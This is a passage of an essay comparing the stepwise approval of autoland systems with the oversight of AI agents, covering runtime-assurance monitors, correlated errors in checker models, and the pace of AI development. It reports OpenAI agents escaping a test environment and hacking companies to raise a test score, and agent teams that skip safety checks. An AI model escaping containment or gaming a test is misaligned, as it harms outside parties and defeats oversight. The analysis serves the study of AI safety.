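The design also gave conscious pilots little help. While Autoland was engaged, the crew could transmit only on the emergency frequency. The Air Current found that the manual supplement didn't mention that Autoland can't go around. If another aircraft had blocked the runway, the pilots would have had to work out that they needed to disconnect the system and climb away by hand. Autoland's designers had left the pilot out to avoid the old problem of expecting one to supervise an autopilot near the ground, but a conscious crew still faced that problem.

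Garmin says that the system performed as expected, but a single success is statistically consistent with a success rate as low as 5 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Autoland fails less than 1 time in 100 would take about 300 emergencies without a failure. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counted only one activation. Autoland still reached piston aircraft in 2025 and a twin-engined jet in February 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). The case for each new type therefore rests on analysis and test flights, with almost no evidence from service.

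### Why a learned runway detector is harder to certify

Garmin's engineers designed Autoland's control laws and its method for choosing an airport, so they can explain why it picked one runway over another. A system that finds the runway in camera images usually relies on a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit outputs the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the network gives the right answers for a large set of examples, such as images in which people have marked the runway.

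For conventional aircraft software, engineers write down what the system must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can write a complete requirement for which patterns of pixels are a runway, so the images used to train a model supply part of it. If few of those images show wet runways at dusk, the requirement has a gap that nobody will find by reading the code. EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

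Testing can't fill the gap, because there are too many possible images. Even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more possible versions than a number with 24,000 digits can count. That wouldn't matter if results between tests were predictable, as they are with BLEU's flare law. But a network may behave quite differently between two tests. Here is one with a single input, *x*, and three units:

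output = 100 × max(0, *x* − 0.45) − 200 × max(0, *x* − 0.5) + 100 × max(0, *x* − 0.55)

The output is zero at *x* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.6, but 5 at *x* = 0.5. A tester who tried only the first two inputs might expect zero in between and miss the 5, even though the network always gives the same output for the same input.

Airbus tested camera-based take-off and landing on an A350-1000 airliner in a two-year project that ended in June 2020. Of more than 500 flights, about 450 collected video and six tested automatic flight, each with five take-offs and landings. Thirty good landings would show that fewer than about 1 in 10 go wrong. The flights showed that the technique could work, but certification requires evidence about landings nobody has flown, and in this case that evidence depends heavily on whether the video is representative.

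### Guidance and draft rules

EASA classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists them, Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It set a deadline of 12 August for comments.

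EASA's guidance adds a second cycle to the usual engineering process. Engineers normally work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests, which makes a V shape on a diagram. The added cycle turns the V into a W. In it, the developer must also show that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that training worked, and that the finished model behaves stably across those conditions.

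Binding rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, for particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

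In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than certification requirements. It recommends starting with lower-risk applications, and it distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The distinction matters because a test result for a system that keeps learning may be out of date by the next flight.

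Both agencies expect to draw on a standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry bodies that formed a joint committee in 2019. The draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, went out for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of 31 December. A German study completed after early June 2026 still described the standard as forthcoming.

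### Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification uses mathematics to check a requirement for every input in a range, including untested ones. Suppose the three-unit network must never output more than 10 when *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A quick method finds the range of each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 15, the second between −20 and 0, and the third between 0 and 5, so the output can't exceed 20. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement.

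An exact method checks every combination of units being on or off, since each unit gives zero when off and a straight line when on. It finds that the output never exceeds 5, which meets the requirement. Three units have at most 8 combinations, but a network with three layers of 50 units could have 2¹⁵⁰, or more than 10⁴⁵. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the work can still grow exponentially.

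*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026), the German study mentioned above, reviews what these methods have achieved in collision avoidance. A solver called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. But no existing tool is both complete and able to handle large networks. A proof also needs a precise requirement, which can be written for "never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left" but not for "find the runway".

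### A safety net for collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is an unusual use of neural networks because engineers already know the right answers. They calculate the best advice for each combination of distance, direction and other conditions, and store it in a table. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal part takes more than 2 gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has only about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store most of the same advice in much less space, but some of the advice it gives is wrong.

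Christensen and colleagues correct the errors with a safety net, which works in four steps:

1. Train a network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry it gets wrong in a small list of exceptions.
4. In flight, check the list first, and use the network only if the situation isn't on it.

They tested this on two simplified, open-source systems. The horizontal one used 40 networks, each covering 53,792 situations, and the vertical one used 9 networks, each covering about 4 million. The best designs had three to five layers of 50 to 100 units and gave the right advice at least 97 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, one horizontal network would need about 1,600 exceptions. The safety net made the horizontal system almost 1,000 times smaller and the vertical one more than 10 times smaller, and the combined system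 matched every entry in the table.

Developers normally keep test data separate from training data to find out how a network handles cases it hasn't seen. Here they used the whole table for both, which is legitimate because the network only has to compress a finite list of answers, and step 2 checks every one.

But the guarantee holds only at the table's entries. The horizontal table has 41 bearings, about one every 9 degrees, and a real aircraft will usually be between two of them. The system can round to the nearest entry, which adds an error that engineers must show is harmless, or use the network's unproven answer. An earlier version of the safety net avoided this problem by verifying whole regions between entries, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft would be closest.

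The simplified tables are also up to 10,000 times smaller than those of the full collision-avoidance systems. The method needs a complete table of right answers to start from, and none exists for camera images of runways, let alone for the requests people make of general-purpose AI agents.

### Monitors that take over

Another approach, called runtime assurance, lets the network control the aircraft but pairs it with conventional software that engineers can certify by older methods. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with set limits, and if the aircraft is about to cross one, a simpler backup controller takes over. This resembles the monitored autopilots of the VC10, except that the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is about to cross a limit, not calculate what the network should have done.

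The monitor must act while the backup can still recover:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose an aircraft on approach must stay within 30 metres of the centreline, and the backup takes 1 second to respond and can then slow a sideways drift by 1 metre per second every second. If the aircraft is drifting outwards at 3 metres per second, the backup needs 7.5 metres to stop it, so the monitor must take over by 22.5 metres from the centreline. At 6 metres per second, the backup needs 24 metres, so the monitor must take over by 6 metres from the centreline. Cautious limits therefore cause nuisance disconnects like the Trident's, because the monitor will sometimes interrupt a network that was about to correct the drift itself.

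The monitor also needs an independent source of position. If its only source is the camera network, and the network misidentifies a taxiway as the runway, the monitor will calculate that the aircraft is lined up correctly. A satellite position or an ILS beam could expose the error, though an aircraft that always has reliable guidance from either one needs the camera less. The backup also needs a safe course of action. At 200 feet it can go around, but in the last few feet it may have to finish the landing, which requires a reliable position.

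*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime assurance to a learned controller that points a spacecraft. It describes a "trust gap", in which engineers haven't tested a system enough to trust it and don't trust it enough to test it widely. The paper's answer is to test the controller in simulations, then on the flight processor, then with real hardware, and finally in orbit with runtime assurance in place. It notes that early experiments have concentrated on pointing, probably because pointing is simpler to learn than steering the spacecraft's path and mistakes are less dangerous. This gradual testing resembles how autopilots gained authority, but runtime assurance protects only against dangers that engineers have thought to define.

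### What regulators have approved

The FAA and EASA have approved Garmin's Autoland, which has authority over the whole aircraft, only for use in emergencies. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed the assurance level of Autoland's software. These levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level C corresponds to "major" failures, which is how Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation.

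For learned systems, Christensen and colleagues' review offers evidence from demonstrations, not approvals. Researchers have shown that the conventional process can accommodate machine learning up to level C in a few applications, including one that recognises runway signs. The standard methods aren't enough for levels A and B, which would include a system that lands an airliner in fog. In its September 2026 paper, EASA says the industry is still exploring using AI to assist pilots and controllers, and it expects early uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

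## 2023 to 2026: How AI agents are being given authority

Aviation regulators have not yet approved a learned system that lands an airliner, but AI agents already work in other fields under much lighter rules. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Most are language models with access to tools, a combination that developers began to offer widely in 2023.

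### Tools, permissions and approval

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a set format, for example to read a file, run a program or send an email. Ordinary software around the model checks the request against a list of permissions, then carries it out, refuses it or refers it to a person. The result goes back to the model, which keeps writing requests until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

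The measures of an autopilot's authority apply fairly well to AI agents. An agent's tools correspond to the controls an autopilot can move, and its permissions correspond to the limits on how far the autopilot can move them. An agent might be allowed to read a database but not change it, or to spend no more than $50. Its authority also depends on how long it can work before anyone checks it, and whether a person can stop it or reverse what it has done.

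Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action an agent takes. If the agent takes 300 actions and each approval takes 10 seconds, the person spends 50 minutes approving them, and probably reads the last request less carefully than the first. Most coding agents therefore let users approve some or all kinds of action in advance.

### What users allow in practice

The best public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents built on its models. Claude Code's default setting requires approval for each action. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

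Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, where more goes wrong. An interruption also shows only that the user noticed something.

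The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust was part of the cause. Individual users gave the agent more authority by changing a setting, whereas regulators extended the authority of autopilots by lowering minimum heights. Anthropic later reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

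Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents of all kinds. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent of actions) than for the simplest (87 per cent). Airlines did the opposite and automated the hardest part of the flight last. Anthropic's figures are rough, because Claude itself classified the actions without access to every safeguard that customers had built.

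### Scales of autonomy

Programmers often describe an agent's autonomy with a single number. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* discusses programmer Steve Yegge's popular scale, which runs from using no AI to building a system that coordinates many agents. The scale measures how heavily a programmer relies on AI, but not how much damage an agent could do.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses six dimensions instead: how wide a range of actions the agent can take, how much authority it has to make commitments, how fast it acts, how it can be overridden, how strongly its actions affect later ones, and how tight its limits are. For example, if two equally capable agents handle a shop's stock orders, but one only drafts them while the other places them, the second has more authority to commit the shop's money.

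They would expand an agent's autonomy only where there is a measurable warning sign, a response agreed in advance and a named person to take over. For the shop, the warning sign might be staff cancelling more than 2 per cent of orders. The agent would then go back to drafting orders, and the manager would decide when it could place them again. The paper proposes this design but doesn't test it in service.

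### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah's trials of medical AI are closer to the way airlines introduced automatic landing. The state's AI office, together with the agency that licenses doctors, can relax a rule for one company's product, initially for up to 12 months. In October 2026 the office let Nolla Health's AI write patients' first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Its agreement with Nolla limits the relief to the uses in the company's proposal and disclaims any state endorsement of the product (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

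In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, and can't order pills. The system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. These rules limit the AI's authority, but some of them depend on patients answering truthfully.

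The stages below combine the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) with the state's account in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Patients | Human review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
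| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 per cent each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes a different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Both versions relax physician review in the same order. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. A severe adverse event at any stage returns the system to full physician review.

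### What the pilot can show

By the rule used earlier for automatic landings, 500 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. That bound is 60,000 times the British limit for fatal accidents in automatic landing. The comparison is a little unfair because the wrong acne cream usually causes only irritation, so Utah can reasonably accept much weaker evidence.

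Even if physicians would disagree with 7 per cent of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 29 per cent chance of meeting the target of 95 per cent agreement in 100 cases. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations, which could still mean nearly 20 disagreements in 500 cases.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams. An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with this AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but comparing their decisions can't reveal a mistake that the AI and the doctors both make.

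Sampling in the third stage would catch common errors but not rare ones. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A 10 per cent sample misses all 10 about 35 per cent of the time, but the chance of this happening three months in a row is only 4 per cent. If just 1 prescription in 10,000 is wrong, an error occurs every 10 months, and reviewers would take about eight years on average to find the first, though they would find it sooner if the patient reported a side effect.

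The renewal pilot also had a problem with how it counted evidence. It originally moved to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The pilot covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs and has removed two drugs from the list.

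In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. It objected that nobody had consulted it, and that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and the board now has a working group that reviews new proposals. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to staged pilot programs in general because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is fair, but it also fits the way flight crews handed over to autoland. The stronger objection is that the numbers at each stage are small.

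### How the grounds for trust compare with autoland's

The Trident's autopilot had one task, and its engineers could list the winds and beam errors it might meet. The acne AI also has a short list of possible outputs, although faces and medical histories vary more than winds do. A coding agent that can run any program has no such list, because running programs lets it do almost anything the computer allows. Dai and colleagues write that "prompts are not enforceable constraints", and a model told to stay within bounds may not follow that instruction.

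Unlike BLEU's flare law, a language model is not predictable between tests. It may respond quite differently when only a few words of a request change. Many models also generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. An agent that completes a task correctly 20 times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. When a developer replaces the model, which may happen several times a year, testers can't assume that the old results still apply.

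An AI agent's mistakes are usually easier to undo than those of an automatic landing system. Just above the runway, a pilot had almost no time to correct a severe fault. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's code, and a patient can stop using a cream. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions will take about four that nobody can undo. A person could review and approve those four and let the agent take the rest on its own, much as crews used the autopilot in cruise but landed by hand. However, the software would have to recognise the four in advance, and a reversible error can still do as much harm as an irreversible one if nobody notices it.

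### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Developers often use a second model to check the first, because people can't read everything an agent does. The check is less reliable if both models have the same blind spots, which is the common-cause problem that Smiths and Elliott faced. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1 task in 1,000. If the checker fails independently and misses 1 error in 20, a dangerous error gets through in 1 task in 20,000. If shared blind spots cause the checker to miss half of the agent's errors, one gets through in 1 task in 2,000.

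Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore doesn't make it independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

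Checking can also fail because each agent leaves it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Having them criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. Autopilot channels didn't have this problem because their checks were automatic.

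Human reviewers are more independent of a model than another model is, but they are not completely independent. Utah's two physicians review each case separately, but both judge a prescription the AI has already written. Their reviews would be better evidence if each physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

### Hunt's 2020 study of aviation

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from aviation. Hunt interviewed experts to find out whether competition was pushing the industry into a "race to the bottom", in which companies cut safety to deploy AI sooner. He found little evidence of this, but some evidence of a long, slow race to the top.

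Aviation still fits that description, since its regulators expect AI to arrive gradually. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator accepts the evidence, but most companies can connect a general-purpose agent to their email or customer records without asking anyone. Utah's AI office has a say over Nolla only because state law already reserved prescribing for licensed clinicians. Hunt's finding therefore supports strict approval rules more than optimism about industries that lack them. AI has also advanced much faster since 2020 than autopilots ever did, which makes slow approval harder to maintain.

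### Bounding a general model

One reply to these doubts is that a general model doesn't need general authority. The acne AI might be able to discuss any disease, but it can prescribe only a few creams. As with runtime assurance in aircraft, engineers then have to prove that the limits hold, but they don't have to predict everything the model might do.

*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this idea to laboratories in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Engineers first define the conditions in which the equipment may operate. Conventional software then simulates and checks each planned step, and a filter corrects commands while the equipment is running. The filter makes the smallest change that keeps the equipment within its limits. For a heater with a limit of 80 degrees, a simple version of the rule is

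fastest allowed heating = *γ* × (80 − temperature)

where *γ* sets how cautious the filter is. With *γ* at 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm by 2 degrees a minute at 60 degrees, but by only 0.2 at 78. If the AI asks for 5 degrees a minute at 60, the filter allows 2. If it asks for 1, the filter changes nothing. As long as the thermometer works and the reaction doesn't produce heat faster than the equipment can remove it, the temperature never exceeds 80, whatever the AI asks for.

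This answer is convincing where engineers can measure the danger and set a limit. It is less convincing for a mixture that gives off a toxic gas nobody thought to list, or for a misleading email, where engineers can't set a limit like 80 degrees. Coding agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no access to live systems. The sandbox contains mistakes while the agent is working, but not once somebody puts the code to use.

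## 2025 to 2026: Whether AI develops slowly enough for a stepwise path

Even when engineers can set limits on a general AI system, they need time to find out whether the limits work. The Trident took two years and eight months to go from its first Autoflare landing with passengers to Category II approval. It took about four more years to reach Category IIIa and another three to reach IIIb. BEA and Smiths were refining the same system throughout that time.

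AI companies replace their systems within months. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above the best one the company had released.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes, according to The Next Web's June 2026 article *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That length used to double every seven months, but the article put the recent pace at roughly every four. Over the 32 months from March 2024 to November 2026, four minutes would grow to about an hour and a half at the slower pace and about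 17 hours at the faster one. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

These figures are a poor guide to reliability, because METR's headline number is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, and an automatic landing system needs a far higher success rate.

Rapid progress also makes tests obsolete. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, the best score rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so there was almost no room left to improve, and companies stopped reporting the score. The FAA, by contrast, still uses touchdown probabilities it published in 1999.

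### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures who led the work, and AI-led projects don't necessarily finish sooner.

To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They tracked an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of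 the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate depends a lot on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

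Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

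Both statements could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do more of the research each month while progress stays on its old trend. Something could also have changed between October and late November. The evidence for a large speed-up comes mainly from one company, and the size of any speed-up is uncertain. But regulators would struggle to keep up even without a speed-up, since new models already arrive every few months.

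### Thirty million trials in three days

BEA's Tridents made about 50,000 automatic landings in 15 years. At that rate, the 30 million landings needed to show a fatal accident rate below one in ten million would have taken 9,000 years. An AI that handles 10 million tasks a day completes 30 million in three days. Could developers replace years of experience with a huge number of trials?

They could if the system and the task stayed the same. But a new model may fail where the old one succeeded, and a total that mixes many tasks can hide how few of them were dangerous. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 involves changing a hospital's live records. Thirty million tasks without a failure would include only 30,000 of these, so the failure rate for them could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. If a type of task makes up only one in a million, there would be just 30 trials, and its failure rate could be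 as high as about 1 in 10. The Trident had the same problem because few of its automatic landings were in fog.

People can also change the task deliberately by finding and exploiting an AI system's weaknesses, whereas fog doesn't adapt to an autopilot. If somebody discovers on the fourth day how to make an agent reveal passwords, the first 30 million tasks don't show how it will perform afterward. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so the failures may come all at once.

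The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each failure. Everyone aboard notices when an aircraft lands beside the runway, but a programmer may not notice a subtle security flaw. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, and notice none in *n* tasks,

95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

If only 1 failure in 100 is noticed, the limit for 30 million tasks rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Some failures also take time to appear. If criminals typically need six months to find and exploit a flaw in a program, three days of trials will reveal almost none of these failures, however many programs the AI writes.

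Early failures must also be survivable, because a system that runs quickly also fails quickly:

failures before anyone intervenes = failure rate × tasks per day × days until someone intervenes

An AI that does 10 million tasks a day and fails once in a million tasks fails 10 times a day. If its developer takes two weeks to find the cause and withdraw the model, it fails 140 times in that period. An autopilot that failed once in a million landings would fail about once in 300 years at the Trident's rate of 3,300 landings a year. A developer can reduce the harm by giving a new model to 1 per cent of users first, but collecting the evidence then takes 100 times as long, or 300 days instead of three.

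AI can harm outsiders even before it is released, whereas BLEU's test flights mostly endangered their own crews. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was limited, but the worst failure AI researchers worry about is a system that people can no longer control, and nobody could learn how often that happens by waiting for a few cases.

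Investigators and regulators need time as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, assessed models that Anthropic had as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had at least two newer models.

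### The case that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have more time than these release dates suggest. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to buy it, connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

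Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when owners rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors, which took decades. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

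They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Experiences like this make hospitals more cautious, and safety rules slow adoption further.

Automatic landing fits this account well. BLEU passed 2,000 automatic landings in 1958, but passengers didn't land automatically in fog until 1969, partly because airports needed better radio beams and crews needed training. AI agents often need less preparation, since programmers already have the computers and can give an agent more authority by changing a setting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models had taken only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing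 most of the code at major AI companies. Those companies are unusually eager users, though, so their experience is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or an airline will adopt AI.

The argument is strongest for fields with approval rules, such as medicine and aviation. It doesn't cover misuse, because a criminal doesn't need a regulator's permission or a long training programme. It also doesn't cover what happens inside an AI company before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents.

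### Research with no customers to wait for

An AI company that uses its own model for research is both the developer and the customer. It can start using the model as soon as training ends, which removes most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate implies for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her argument starts by dividing progress into two parts:

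rate of progress = contribution from computing power + contribution from better methods

Suppose computing power and methods each originally contributed half of progress, for a total rate of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the rate of progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its old rate, the new total is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and methods must be improving three times as fast as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

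Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In her simple model, the two matter equally:

rate at which methods improve ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power for experiments, doubling this rate takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. If each faster generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

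The result depends heavily on the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all companies' models, methods are improving 1.8 times as fast (0.9 instead of 0.5), which takes about 3 times the labour. If progress is 1.1 times as fast, it takes less than 1.5 times the labour. The staff's estimate supports the higher figure, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

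A shortage of computing power might also slow progress, since researchers who think ten times faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. According to The Decoder, computing power is the only remaining limit on progress in the most extreme scenario Anthropic has described. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year. For superintelligence to arrive within a year, the acceleration would have to continue through several generations of models, and one year of data can't establish that it will. But even by METR's central estimate, one year brought as much progress as two years at the old rate, which gave regulators half as much time between steps.

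### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asked for preparing ways to slow down, not for slowing down immediately.

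They turned to the government because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Airlines had less of this problem because every British airline needed approval before landing automatically in fog. The letter by itself does not slow AI development, and its value would come from the tools, such as a way for one country to check that another's companies have slowed down.

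### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law to slow it down. According to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The law would set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

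The most novel part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed to build its successor by a third. The build times are 90 days, 60, 40 and so on. They never add up to more than 270 days, so without a wait, the company in this example could build unlimited generations within a year. Real training takes too long for that, but the example shows how a chain of improvements could speed up. The table assumes that work on the next model stops during each wait.

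| Waiting period | Generations finished in the first year | Most possible in any later year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 3 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2 | 4 |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect while models take months to build, but a large one if AI shortens the work to weeks or days. In practice, the company would keep working with its older model during the wait, so the delay would slow progress less than the table shows.

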